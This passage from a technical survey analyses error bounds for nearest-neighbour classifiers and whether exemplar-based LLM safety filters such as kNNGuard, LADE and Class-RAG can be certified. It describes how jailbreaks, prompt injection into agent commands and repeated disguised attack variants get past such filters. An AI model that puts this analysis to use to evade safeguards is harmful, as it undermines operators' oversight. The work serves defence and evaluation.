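The proof uses an imaginary second sample from P. It moves from the true error rate to the leave-one-out estimate in stages, first measuring errors on the imaginary examples and then on the real ones. Because all the examples come from the same distribution, shuffling the two samples together does not change the probabilities, and the average errors on the two samples probably differ only slightly. γ_d limits how many nearest neighbours can change when the imaginary examples are added to the real sample.

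The second term usually dominates, so the range is of order (k/n)^(1/3) for a fixed dimension. In two dimensions with k = 1 and δ = 0.05, the range is ±16.1 points for a million exemplars and ±74.5 points for 10,000. If γ_d is set to its upper limit of 3^d − 1, a range of ±10 points in 384 dimensions requires about 10^189 exemplars. Devroye and Wagner did not know whether a bound of this kind has to depend on dimension.

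A related estimate removes p of the n examples at a time and averages over every possible choice of those p. For n = 10,000 and p = 1,000 there are about 10^1410 choices, but *Theoretical Analysis of Cross-Validation for Estimating the Risk of the k-Nearest Neighbor* (Celisse and Mary-Huard, 2018) gives an exact formula that needs a number of operations proportional to pn.

The formula works because k-NN depends on so few exemplars. With 1-NN, a removed example's nearest neighbour is still available in about 90% of the choices of which other examples to remove, and it supplies the label. In about 9%, the nearest is missing but the second nearest is available, and so on. The average over all choices is therefore a short weighted sum over neighbours. Celisse and Mary-Huard note that this estimate has the same bias as ordinary cross-validation, which splits the data into a few blocks, but a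 smaller variance. However, it estimates the error of classifiers with n − p exemplars, so a statement about the full classifier also needs a bound on the difference between the two errors.

### The speculate-correct method

*Speculate-Correct Error Bounds for k-Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* (Bax, Weng and Tian, 2014) gives an exponential error bound, independent of dimension, for the full classifier. The method starts with a held-out estimate and corrects for the effect of holding data out.

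Let g be the classifier built from the full sample, and let V₁ and V₂ be two separate sets of m examples from that sample. Let g₋₁ be the classifier built without V₁, g₋₂ the one built without V₂, and g₋₁₂ the one built without either.

1. Withhold V₁ and measure the error rate of g₋₁ on it. This would estimate the error rate of g if withholding V₁ changed no predictions.

2. Identify the correction. The two classifiers' error rates can differ only because of inputs where their predictions differ, so

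   R(g) = R(g₋₁) + Pr(g ≠ g₋₁ and g errs) − Pr(g ≠ g₋₁ and g₋₁ errs).

3. Estimate the correction with V₂. Both g and g₋₁ contain V₂, so it is not a fair test set for them. The method compares g₋₂ with g₋₁₂ instead. It adds the share of V₂ on which they differ and g₋₂ errs, and subtracts the share on which they differ and g₋₁₂ errs.

4. Bound what remains. The correction is biased only because of inputs where withholding V₁ matters and withholding V₂ matters too. For that to happen, each set must contain an example closer to the input than the k-th nearest example outside both sets.

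With a million examples, k = 1 and 10,000 examples in each set, V₁ has a 1% chance of containing the nearest neighbour of a new input. The condition in step 4 holds with a probability of about 0.02%, so the four remaining bias terms together contribute at most 0.08 percentage points.

More sets reduce the bias further. With r sets there are 2^r − 1 estimates, and the remaining bias is at most

(2e(k + r − 1)m/n)^r.

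Smaller sets reduce this quantity but make each estimate noisier. A division into sets could also be unlucky, for example if the withheld examples lie close to most of the population. Bax and colleagues therefore average over all orderings of the sample, and approximate that average by sampling orderings at random.

The method uses the i.i.d. assumption when it treats each withheld set as a fresh test set from P. The bound in step 4 follows from the random reordering and holds for any fixed sample and input.

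When r grows like ln n, the range is of order √((k + ln n)/n). Earlier exponential bounds had ranges of order (k/n)^(1/3), or (k/n)^(2/5) in expectation. The "distance" can be any function that assigns a number to a pair of inputs, and need not be symmetric or satisfy the triangle inequality.

(The main theorem as printed puts the probability that the estimate is within range at no more than δ. The inequality is reversed, as the lemma before it shows: the probability of being outside the range is at most δ. The corollary contains the same slip.)

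The constants are large. For the version that a computer can evaluate efficiently, r is ln √n rounded up, and the range is

A + 2/√n + √(2r ln(4/δ)/n) + 2^r ln(4/δ)/(3n),

where

A = (1/(1 − 1/e)) · √(q/(n − q)) · (1.06√(ln(4/δ)) + 3.22)/√2 and q = 2e²(k + r − 1).

With a million exemplars, k = 1 and δ = 0.05, r is 7 and q is about 103. A contributes 6.2 points, and the other three terms contribute 0.2, 0.8 and 0.02, for a total of ±7.2 points. The total rises to ±21.1 points with 100,000 exemplars and to ±61.6 points with 10,000, which is too wide to be useful. kNNGuard's bank has 100 exemplars. At that size, with k = 13, q is about 222, so the formula contains the square root of a negative number and gives no bound.

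For a million exemplars at δ = 0.05, the simpler leave-one-out bound has a range of ±1.2 points, which is six times tighter than the speculate-correct bound. At δ = 0.001, both ranges are roughly ±8.5 points. At δ = 10⁻⁶, the speculate-correct range is still only ±10.1 points, so that method is useful when a failure has to be extremely unlikely.

Numerically optimising the constants improves the bound considerably. At δ = 0.05, a later version gives ranges from about 5 points (100,000 exemplars, k = 3) to about 17.5 points (20,000 exemplars, k = 13). Devroye and Wagner's refined mean-square bound for k-NN, which has √k in place of k, gives 5.9 and 18.8 points in the same two cases.

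### Small samples with known test inputs

With only a hundred examples, bounding the number of errors on a particular batch of inputs is easier than bounding the error rate on the whole population. Bax and Callejas (2008), in *An Error Bound Based on a Worst Likely Assignment*, bound the batch errors by considering every possible set of labels for the batch.

Suppose there are 90 labelled examples and 10 new inputs without labels. The new inputs have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible labellings, one of which is correct. For each labelling, the method runs a leave-one-out test on all 100 examples and records which are misclassified. If there are three errors, all among the new inputs, the method rejects the labelling at δ = 0.05, because a random choice of 10 examples out of 100 would contain all three with a probability of only 0.07%. If there is a single error, also among the new inputs, the corresponding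 probability is 10%, and the method keeps the labelling.

The correct labelling survives with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound is therefore the largest number of mistakes the classifier would make on the 10 inputs under any surviving labelling.

This argument relies on every division of the 100 examples into 90 and 10 being equally likely. I.i.d. sampling guarantees that, but exchangeability is enough. In its most general form, the method may have to retrain the classifier for every labelling and every division, here 1,024 × 1.7 × 10¹³ times. Using leave-one-out errors avoids the retraining, and Bax and Callejas also give an efficient algorithm for 1-NN.

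### Sample compression

Sometimes a few exemplars do the work of the whole sample. Suppose that s of the n examples, used as the exemplars of a 1-NN classifier, correctly label the other n − s. Then with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate of this smaller classifier is at most

[ln C(n, s) + ln(n/δ)]/(n − s).

For n = 10,000, s = 100 and δ = 0.05, this is 5.7%.

To prove the bound, we choose s positions in the sample before seeing the data. The examples in those positions define a classifier, and because the data are i.i.d., the other n − s examples are an independent test set for it. If the classifier's error rate is above ε, it labels all n − s test examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^(n−s), which is below e^(−ε(n−s)).

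The user chooses the s examples after seeing the data, so the bound must hold for every possible choice. There are C(n, s) subsets of size s and at most n sizes. Giving each subset a failure probability of δ/(n · C(n, s)) and solving for ε produces the formula. The bound therefore holds no matter how the user found the subset or how many candidates they tried.

Gottlieb and colleagues state a slightly looser version, (1/(n − s)) · ((s + 1) ln n + ln(1/δ)), which gives 9.4% in the same example. It is looser because n^s counts ordered lists of examples, but the order of the exemplars does not affect 1-NN except when there are ties.

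The bound rises quickly with s. With 10,000 examples, it is 0.9% for s = 10, 36% for s = 1,000 and about 50% for s = 1,500.

Even if the 100 exemplars mislabel 100 of the remaining 9,900 examples, the general formula in Gottlieb and colleagues still bounds the error at 22.8%. This bound is loose because the formula, like Hoeffding's inequality, allows for the largest possible variance. Applying the Clopper–Pearson bound to each subset, with δ/(n · C(n, s)) in place of δ, lowers the error bound to about 8.6%.

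### Margins and the size of the subset

Whether a small subset exists depends on how well separated the classes are in the data. The margin γ of a sample is the smallest distance between two examples with opposite labels, divided by the largest distance between any two examples. Gottlieb and colleagues use γ in a simple algorithm that rescales the distances so that the largest is 1, then goes through the sample and keeps an example only if it lies at least γ from every example already kept.

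Every discarded example then has a retained one less than γ away. Examples with the opposite label are at least γ away, so the nearest retained example must have the right label. The subset therefore classifies the whole sample correctly. Its size is at most ⌈1/γ⌉^(D+1), where D is the doubling dimension of the sample. For D = 2 and γ = 0.2, this limit is 125 examples, which gives an error bound of 6.9% when n = 10,000. The user doesn't need to know D, because they can run the algorithm and count the retained examples.

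*A Bayes consistent 1-NN classifier* (2014) traces earlier, more complicated margin bounds to a 2004 observation by von Luxburg and Bousquet that 1-NN is in a sense equivalent to fitting a Lipschitz function through the labels and predicting its sign. A wide margin permits a gently sloping function, and there are fewer such functions to account for. But in the version that Gottlieb and colleagues cite for comparison, 16/γ replaces 1/γ. For D = 2 and γ = 0.2, the count rises from 125 to 512,000, and the bound is vacuous for samples of fewer than about 400 million points.

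Real classes often overlap, and a single mislabelled example can reduce the margin to almost nothing. The remedy is to delete some examples close to the opposite class and count each deletion as a mistake. Deleting more gives a wider margin and a smaller subset, but more mistakes. Gottlieb and colleagues can find the deletions that minimise their bound in time of order n^4.376, or deletions that bring it within a factor of four of the minimum in time close to n².

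The algorithm does not always find the smallest subset that classifies the sample correctly. Finding that subset is NP-hard, and Gottlieb and colleagues prove that even approximating it reasonably well is too. The bound holds for any subset, though, so a poor search only loosens it.

*Near-optimal sample compression for nearest neighbors* also reports experiments on seven tasks of recognising a type of forest from geographical data. Each training sample had 2,000 examples. The basic algorithm kept about 1,600 to 1,985 of these on average. A further pruning step reduced this to between 167 and 1,861, depending on the task and the distance used.

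For 167 exemplars out of 2,000, the compression formula gives a bound of 32%, although the pruned classifier's test error on that task was below 1%. For 1,861 exemplars the bound is vacuous. An older greedy method due to Hart retained only about 30 examples on the easiest task, for which the formula gives 8.3%, but its classifiers were generally less accurate. (These figures treat the samples as i.i.d., whereas the experimenters drew exactly 1,000 examples from each class.)

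*Nearly optimal classification for semimetrics* (2015) extends the approach to distances that violate the triangle inequality, such as the cosine distance commonly used for embeddings. The argument about discarded examples stays the same, and only the limit on the subset's size changes.

*Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (2020) removes the factor of ln n from the bound. The proof uses the fact that deleting an example outside the subset would leave the subset unchanged. When the subset makes no mistakes, the new bound is

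(32/n) · (4s + ln(4e/δ)).

For n = 10,000 and s = 100, the new bound is 130%, compared with 5.7% from the simple formula. Because the new bound multiplies s/n by 128, it is tighter only when n exceeds about 10^55 times s.

### What each method costs

The table compares the methods for 1-NN at δ = 0.05, given the same total number of labelled examples. The held-out method sets aside a tenth of them.

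| Method | Classifier covered | 10,000 examples | 1,000,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data, Hoeffding | Built from the other nine tenths | ±4.3 points | ±0.4 points |
| Leave-one-out, mean-square bound | Full sample | ±11.8 points | ±1.2 points |
| Leave-one-out, exponential bound in two dimensions | Full sample | ±74.5 points | ±16.1 points |
| Speculate-correct, explicit formula | Full sample | ±61.6 points | ±7.2 points |
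| Compression to 100 exemplars without mistakes | The 100 exemplars | at most 5.7% | at most 0.1% |

Compression gives an excellent error bound with a million examples, but only if 100 exemplars can correctly label the other 999,900, and few real problems are so cleanly separated. Compression also makes the classifier smaller, so it needs less memory and runs faster.

For most purposes held-out data are the best choice. Holding data out leaves fewer exemplars, but the resulting loss of accuracy is usually small. If the excess error falls at the rate n^(−2/(d+2)), the worst-case rate from the previous section with β = 1, then removing a tenth of the exemplars raises it by about 5% of its value in two dimensions and by only about 0.05% in 384 dimensions. When extra exemplars improve a classifier this slowly, a labelled example is more useful as a test case than as an exemplar.

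## Filters that decide by comparison with stored examples

The bounds so far apply to a majority vote among the nearest exemplars. Filters for language models rarely use exactly this rule. Some weight the votes, some store exemplars of only one class, some replace the exemplars with averages, and one passes the nearest exemplars to another language model.

### How kNNGuard scores a prompt

kNNGuard decides whether a language model should answer a prompt. For each domain, such as medical questions, its reference bank holds 50 prompts to allow and 50 to reject. Nobody has to train it, because it takes its embeddings from an existing language model. Such a model splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector for every token, called a hidden state. The last token's hidden state can serve as a summary of the prompt, because the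 model has read everything before it.

Ronchetti (2026) tested the filter and found it much less accurate on long prompts, and gives the full procedure in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*.

1. Add an instruction that asks the model to sort inputs into on-topic and off-topic, and run the model once. Record the last token's hidden state at nine evenly spaced layers.
2. Standardise each hidden state. From every coordinate, subtract the bank's mean and divide by the bank's standard deviation, so that coordinates with large values don't dominate.
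3. At each layer, compute the cosine distance to all 100 exemplars, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.
4. Take the 13 nearest exemplars and give each a vote of 1/distance. The layer's score is the rejected prompts' share of the total vote.
5. Average the nine scores with weights proportional to e^J. Here J measures how well a layer separates the classes: it is the squared distance between the two class means, divided by the spread within the classes.
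6. Compute another score in the same way from a sentence embedding with 384 coordinates, which a small separate model produces.
7. Combine the two scores. A score's confidence is its distance from 0.5. If one score is more confident by over 0.1, use it alone. Otherwise, average the two in proportion to their confidence. Block the prompt if the result is above a threshold.

The weighting in step 4 can overturn a majority. Suppose eight of the 13 neighbours are rejected prompts at distance 0.5, and five are allowed prompts at distance 0.25. The weighted votes are 16 for rejecting and 20 for allowing, so the score is 0.44. In step 7, scores of 0.9 and 0.4 give a final score of 0.9, because the first has a confidence of 0.4 and the second only 0.1. Scores of 0.7 and 0.35 are about equally confident, so the final score is their average weighted by confidence, 0.55.

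### kNNGuard's results

Abdelfattah and colleagues tested the filter on six domains: code instructions, code outputs, medical prompts, general safety, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) and prompt injection (instructions that an attacker inserts into a model's input). Their main measure is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of blocked prompts that should have been blocked) and recall (the share of prompts the filter should have blocked that it did block).

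| Filter | Average F1 | Miss rate plus false-alarm rate | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNNGuard | 87.4% | 26.3% | 47 ms |
| Llama Nemotron Topic Guard V1 | 82.7% | 44.2% | 126 ms |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | 79.2% | 35.9% | 455 ms |

The two competitors are language models that their developers fine-tuned, or trained further, for this task. Abdelfattah and colleagues tested each only on the domains relevant to it and warn that the results are not fully comparable.

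F1 also varied widely between domains. It was 99.1% on code instructions, 99.3% on code outputs and 95.3% on medical prompts, with false-alarm rates of at most 0.9%. If the overall average weights all six domains equally, the other three must average about 77%. kNNGuard is therefore very good at recognising off-topic prompts but much weaker on prompts designed to deceive it.

### Filters that store only one class

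LADE is a filter from October 2026 that stores only harmful examples. In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) base it on the probabilities a language model gives to each possible first token of its answer. "Dark knowledge" is the information in these probabilities other than which token is most likely. Lee and colleagues compared 253 harmful queries with a set of benign ones and kept the 500 tokens whose average probability differed most between the two sets. A query's embedding is the list of its probabilities for those tokens, rescaled to add up to 1.

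The 253 harmful queries serve as the reference bank. LADE computes a new query's mean distance to its five nearest exemplars and blocks the query if this distance is at most a threshold τ. To set τ, Lee and colleagues repeatedly resample the exemplars' own distances, find the value that covers 90% of each resample, and take the median of these values. LADE should therefore miss roughly 10% of queries like the exemplars. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it blocked 87.7% of the queries in the benchmark that supplied the exemplars.

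On ten other datasets, LADE averaged 96.9% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for WildGuard, a fine-tuned safety model. LADE took 34 milliseconds per input, while WildGuard took 553. But LADE's protection varies with the model it defends. On Gemma-7B-it, 41 of 50 prompts from an automated attack called AutoDAN drew a harmful answer, compared with 42 without any defence.

Trust the Typical, or T3, stores only safe prompts. In Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), *Trust The Typical*, the bank has about 40,000 of them, in equal parts from three public collections of instructions and conversations. Three embedding models encode every prompt. Around each safe prompt, T3 draws a ball that reaches to its k-th nearest safe neighbour, and around each new prompt a ball that reaches to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other new prompts. It then computes four statistics in each embedding:

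- whether the new prompt lies in any safe prompt's ball;
- how many of those balls contain it, on a fixed scale;
- what share of the safe prompts lie in the new prompt's ball;
- whether any safe prompt lies there at all.

A density model fitted to safe prompts turns the resulting 12 numbers into a score for how unusual the new prompt is. Ganguly and colleagues derive the expected values of some of these numbers when new prompts come from the same distribution as the safe ones. For example, the expected share of safe prompts in the new prompt's ball is k/n, where n is the number of new prompts. The theorem holds for any distribution, but it doesn't bound the miss rate or the false-alarm rate, and it doesn't provide a threshold.

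The two designs rest on opposite observations. Lee and colleagues store harmful queries because they found them tightly clustered and benign ones scattered, whereas Ganguly and colleagues found that safe prompts are concentrated and harmful ones deviate. Both can be right because the two designs use different embeddings. A model with safety training tends to begin its answers to harmful queries in similar ways, even when the topics vary. LADE's results on Gemma-7B support this explanation. It recognised none of the harmful queries in the AdvBench benchmark with the original model, and 90.6% with the version trained to follow instructions.

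T3's best results should be interpreted with caution. When the threshold was set to catch 95% of the offensive posts in the OffensEval benchmark, T3 flagged only 2.0% of safe prompts, while the best competitor flagged 51.7%. But the safe prompts came from the same collections as the bank, and the offensive texts were tweets, so a filter could do well by distinguishing tweets from instructions. On XSTest, where safe and unsafe questions look alike, T3 flagged more than 80% of safe prompts when set to catch 95% of the harmful ones.

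### Averages instead of exemplars

The Latent Prototype Moderator, which Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Understand the Safety of Their Inputs?*, introduced, reduces each class to a prototype, the mean of its hidden states. It compares a new prompt h with each class mean μ by the Mahalanobis distance,

d(h, μ) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. This distance counts a deviation for less in directions where prompts vary a lot anyway. A later version, described in *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes*, makes the comparison at several layers and learns how much weight to give each. With the model OLMo2-7B it reached an average F1 of 90.2% on eight datasets, against 88.9% for WildGuard, and about 1,000 training prompts were enough for competitive results.

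The choice of distance accounts for much of this performance. On Llama-8B, straight-line distance at the last layer gave an F1 of 77.2%. Mahalanobis distance raised it to 86.3%, and using several layers raised it to 88.3%. But when *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) measured distances to the centres of clusters of safe prompts, Mahalanobis distance did worse than simpler distances on most of the larger models.

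The mean of a class can misrepresent it. If harmful prompts form two clusters on opposite sides of the safe ones, their mean falls among the safe prompts, although a k-NN vote would easily separate the two classes. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found the Latent Prototype Moderator competitive on several sets of direct attacks but weaker at detecting malicious instructions embedded in other text.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) also stores a safe and an unsafe mean, but it flags inputs that are far from both as unfamiliar.

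### Exemplars that a language model reads

*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier design from Meta, uses a language model to make the decision. The system retrieves the two nearest safe and two nearest unsafe exemplars, so a vote among them would always tie. Instead, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model receives the exemplars, a short explanation of each label, and the new prompt. The score is the probability the model assigns to the word "unsafe".

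Chen and colleagues tested how closely the model follows its exemplars by swapping all the labels in the bank and removing the explanations. The model's classification changed to "unsafe" for 99.49% of the safe prompts it had classified correctly, but to "safe" for only 12.29% of the unsafe prompts. They attribute the difference to the safety training of the underlying model.

### Which of these are k-NN classifiers

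| Filter | What it stores | How it decides | k-NN in the sense of the theorems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| kNNGuard | 50 allowed and 50 rejected prompts | Weighted votes in ten embeddings | Only in part |
| LADE | 253 harmful queries | Mean distance to the five nearest | No |
| Trust the Typical | About 40,000 safe prompts | Density model on neighbourhood statistics | No |
| Latent Prototype Moderator | One mean per class and a covariance matrix | Distances to the means | No |
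| Class-RAG | 7,050 safe and unsafe prompts | A language model reads four exemplars | No |

kNNGuard comes closest. Its sentence-embedding score is a k-NN vote apart from the weights. The hidden-state score differs more, because the means, standard deviations and layer weights all come from the bank. Removing any exemplar therefore shifts every distance slightly and can change predictions far away from it, so the leave-one-out bounds do not carry over without further argument.

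LADE and T3 use neighbours to measure how familiar an input is. LADE's exemplars all have the same label, so a vote among them would block every input. With a single layer and one covariance matrix for both classes, the Latent Prototype Moderator is a linear classifier, because the points equally far from both means form a flat surface. Its VC dimension is therefore finite, unlike that of 1-NN, but it is still 4,097 when there are 4,096 coordinates. Flat boundaries can produce every labelling of 1,000 typical training prompts, so counting the possible classifiers gives no useful generalisation bound at that sample size.

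Held-out testing does not depend on any of these details, as long as the classifier is fixed and judges each input separately. T3 as defined above does not judge each input separately, because two of its statistics depend on which other prompts are in the batch.

### How designers choose the exemplars

None of these banks is a random sample of what users send. In Ronchetti's tests, kNNGuard's bank held 50 exemplars from each class, drawn at random from a benchmark's training data. Because the classes are balanced, the harmful share of the vote can differ greatly from η in real traffic. If 1% of real traffic is harmful, a neighbourhood where half of the bank's exemplars are harmful corresponds to a true η of about 1%. Even where the vote is 90% harmful, η is only about 8%. Blocking such prompts may still be right if a miss is much worse than a false alarm, but it does not minimise the error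 rate.

To get a variety of examples, Class-RAG groups the safe training prompts for each concept into seven clusters and keeps the most central prompt from each, then does the same for the unsafe prompts. The resulting bank is small and covers many kinds of prompt, but it doesn't reflect how common each kind is, because a cluster of 1,000 prompts and a cluster of ten each contribute one example.

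### Changing and tracing decisions

These filters are attractive mainly because an operator can change the policy by editing the bank of stored examples. Abdelfattah and colleagues built a 100-prompt bank in 7.95 seconds, whereas fine-tuning the same model took nearly seven hours. Chen and colleagues added 1,691 examples to Class-RAG, drawn from the validation portions of two new datasets. On one dataset, the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.229 to 0.791 without retraining.

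Small edits to the stored examples can have less effect than an operator expects. Suppose someone adds a newly discovered attack to a kNNGuard bank, and a variant of it arrives whose other 12 neighbours at some layer are allowed prompts at distance 0.5. If the variant is 0.1 from the new exemplar, the vote is 10 for rejecting and 24 for allowing. The vote favours rejection only if the variant is within about 0.04 of the new exemplar. With prototypes, adding one example to a class of 1,000 moves the mean by about a thousandth of the distance between the mean and that example. The label-swapping test suggests that relabelling Class-RAG's exemplars to make it more permissive would often fail.

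The other attraction is that people can trace a decision to particular exemplars. For kNNGuard, an auditor can list up to 130 votes, 13 in each of ten embeddings, and calculate how much each contributed. For LADE, the evidence is five harmful queries and a distance. A decision based on a prototype cannot be traced this way, because every training example contributes to the mean. Class-RAG was trained to cite the exemplars behind its answer, but in use it outputs only the answer, so an auditor can see which four exemplars it was given but not which of them affected the answer. Tracing helps people find a mislabelled or missing exemplar, but it does not measure how often the filter is wrong.

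### Benchmark scores as evidence

The designers offer benchmark scores, which measure performance on a particular set of test prompts. A certificate also needs a stated population, test prompts drawn from it, and a proved bound on the error across that population.

F1 is especially hard to carry over to another population, because it depends on how common harmful prompts are. A filter that misses 10% of harmful prompts and blocks 10% of harmless ones has an F1 of 90% if half the test prompts are harmful. If one prompt in 100 is harmful, the same filter has an F1 of about 15%, because false alarms outnumber correct blocks by 11 to 1.

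The choice of test data matters just as much. *When Benchmarks Lie* compares ordinary cross-validation, where prompts from the same dataset can appear in both training and testing, with tests on datasets unseen by the classifier. On five datasets with both harmful and harmless prompts, the classifier scored 12.5 points lower on average when the dataset was unseen. Scores also varied widely between unseen datasets of the same type. The classifier scored 90.8% on AdvBench and 42.8% on HarmBench, which are both collections of harmful requests.

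## Whether an error bound can certify an exemplar-based filter

A certificate is a computed number together with a proof, from stated assumptions, that some error rate is no larger than that number. An operator who wants one for an exemplar-based filter needs five premises:

1. The bound applies to the filter as built.
2. It limits the quantity that matters.
3. The number is small enough to be useful.
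4. The test sample comes from the same distribution as the inputs the filter will meet in use.
5. The filter does not change after the test.

Premise 4 stands for now. The calculations below take it for granted, and the next section tests it.

### The filter as built

The leave-one-out, speculate-correct and compression bounds all require an i.i.d. sample of exemplars, and none of the banks in the previous section meets that requirement. Suppose a filter misses 20% of harmful prompts and blocks 2% of harmless ones. A leave-one-out test on a balanced bank like kNNGuard's would give an error rate of about 11%, but on traffic with one harmful prompt in 1,000 the true error rate is about 2%.

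A separate problem is that Lee and colleagues use the same harmful queries to choose LADE's tokens, fill its bank and set its threshold. New harmful queries did not influence the tokens or the bank, so they may well lie farther from the exemplars than the original queries do, and the procedure does not guarantee that the miss rate is at most the intended 10%.

Tuning a filter on the prompts used to test it can make a false error bound much more likely. Suppose a team tries 100 combinations of embedding, k and threshold on the same 50 harmful prompts, and every combination has a true miss rate of 10%. Each has only a 0.5% chance of catching all 50, but if their misses are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one does. For a filter chosen in advance, catching all 50 gives a 95% upper bound of 5.8% on the miss rate. That bound would be false here because the true rate is 10%.

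One remedy is again to divide δ by the number of candidates (the Bonferroni correction). With 100 candidates, the bound for a perfect score rises to 14.1%. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, use this correction for a filter that consists of a language model and a written instruction. Their method, CPS, writes 20 candidate instructions from training data and tests them all on separate data, each with a twentieth of δ. Among those whose bound meets the target, it picks the one that lets through the largest number of harmless inputs. In four of twelve settings, no candidate met the target, so the method returned nothing.

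The other remedy is to freeze the filter and test it on a fresh sample. The Clopper–Pearson bound then applies regardless of how the operator chose the exemplars. The freeze has to cover every component that can affect a decision: the bank, k, the threshold, the embedding model, and any averages or weights computed from the bank.

So premise 1 can be met, but the proof doesn't rely on any property of nearest neighbours. The same calculation would certify a list of banned words. The certificate comes entirely from the test, although the theorems about k-NN may help explain why a filter works.

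### Errors and misses

Suppose one input in 1,000 is harmful. A filter that blocks nothing then has an error rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 100%. In general, if harmful inputs make up a share π of the traffic, a bound B on the error rate allows a miss rate of up to B/π. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 1% this way would require an error bound of 0.001%. To establish that bound, the filter would have to classify about 300,000 random test inputs without a miss or a false positive, though only about 300 of them would be harmful.

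Testing on harmful inputs alone is much simpler. Jawad and colleagues define the risk of their filters as the probability that a malicious input gets through. Unlike the overall error rate, this figure stays the same if attacks become rarer or more common. The operator can bound the false-alarm rate separately on harmless inputs, which are usually plentiful.

A filter with a low average error rate over harmful inputs can still have a high error rate on one kind of input. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that issue commands with several fields, such as the account and amount of a payment. An attacker who plants text in an email may try to change one of these fields. The paper proves that if the average violation rate over all fields is at most α, the rate for a type of field that makes up a share p of the total can be as high as α/p, which occurs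 when all the violations fall on that type.

In the tests, about 12% of fields specified a target, such as a recipient, so an average violation rate of 1% across all fields allows a rate of about 8% on target fields. On one benchmark, a method that limited only the average rate, to 10%, kept it at 2.9% but let through every attacked target field.

The same arithmetic applies to categories of harmful prompt. If requests about weapons make up 2% of harmful prompts, a filter with an overall miss rate of 1% could still miss half of them. Certifying each category separately solves this but takes more data. Certifying a miss rate of 1% in each of ten categories, with 95% confidence in all ten together, takes 528 harmful prompts per category with no misses, compared with 299 in total for a single overall bound of 1%.

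Rare categories may not have enough examples. Rahman and colleagues calibrate each type of field separately, and their method cannot certify a rate below 1/(n + 1) from n examples. For credentials such as passwords, they had at most 22 examples in each calibration set. The lowest rate they could certify, averaged over repeated splits of the data, ranged from 6.7% to 63.6% depending on the model.

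An operator may also care more about whether a determined attacker eventually gets through than about single inputs. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%. Jawad and colleagues tried up to 100 disguised variants of each of 30 attacks. For 80% of the attacks, at least one variant got past a filter whose instruction came from an ordinary optimiser, compared with at most 7% for a filter certified at a 10% miss rate. They treat this as a check on robustness, because the certificate covers only single inputs.

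### How small the bound can be

If a filter catches all of m independent harmful test inputs, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/m), or about 3/m. The table shows how many misses this bound allows per million harmful requests.

| Harmful test inputs, none missed | Bound on the miss rate | Expected misses allowed per million |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
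| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A perfect score on 50 test prompts, the number in the harmful half of kNNGuard's bank, would therefore still be consistent with 58,000 misses. The filter may miss far fewer, but a test of that size is too small to establish this.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how easily a flawed system can pass a red-team test. On AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, a system that fails on one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of a perfect score, and one that fails on one in 10,000 has a 95% chance. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur reviews has 2,100 prompts, so a perfect score on it would bound the failure rate at 0.14%. Kaur concludes that existing benchmarks are large enough to test for harms that occur around 1% of the time but much too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

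These figures assume independent test inputs, but many attack collections consist of paraphrases of a few templates. If 300 prompts are variants of ten attacks and the filter treats all variants of an attack alike, the test amounts to ten trials, and the bound is 26%. The dependence is usually weaker. Under Kaur's rough correction, 520 prompts in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

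Real filters also miss some inputs. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) tabulates how such failures raise the error bound at 90% confidence. For 300 test cases, the bound is 0.8% with no failures, 1.3% with one and 5.1% with ten.

It is unwise to plan a test that only a perfect score can pass. A filter with a true miss rate of 0.5% meets a 1% limit, but it has only a 22% chance of catching all 300 prompts. With 3,000 prompts, the test can allow up to 20 misses and still certify that limit, and the same filter passes about 92% of the time.

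Labelling is the main expense. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes one of the most thorough tests of a filter. The filter was a fine-tuned language model that rejected story continuations in which someone gets hurt. The researchers collected 100,033 passages without selecting for injuries. At least two people labelled each passage, and a third settled disagreements. Only 2,447 passages contained an injury, and the baseline filter missed two of them. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound on its miss rate is 0.26%, which still allows 2,600 misses per million passages that contain an injury.

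Finding 30,000 harmful passages at the same frequency would take about 1.2 million passages and 2.5 million labels. If one input in 1,000 were harmful, it would take 30 million inputs. Using the filter to find the harmful inputs would defeat the purpose, because the sample would leave out the ones the filter misses.

At such low miss rates, labelling errors matter too. Suppose people had wrongly marked one harmless passage in 1,000 as harmful, and the filter treated these like other harmless passages. It would have let about 73 of them through, and each would have counted as a miss. Even the two real misses were not equally clear, since one continuation mentioned a character's death outright and the other only hinted that someone had died in the past.

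### The price in false alarms

A filter that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero, so a bound on misses is useful only if enough harmless inputs get through. The filter that Ziegler and colleagues tested blocked 25.5% of harmless passages. This did little damage because the story generator could produce another passage. But people would probably stop asking questions if a filter refused a quarter of their harmless ones.

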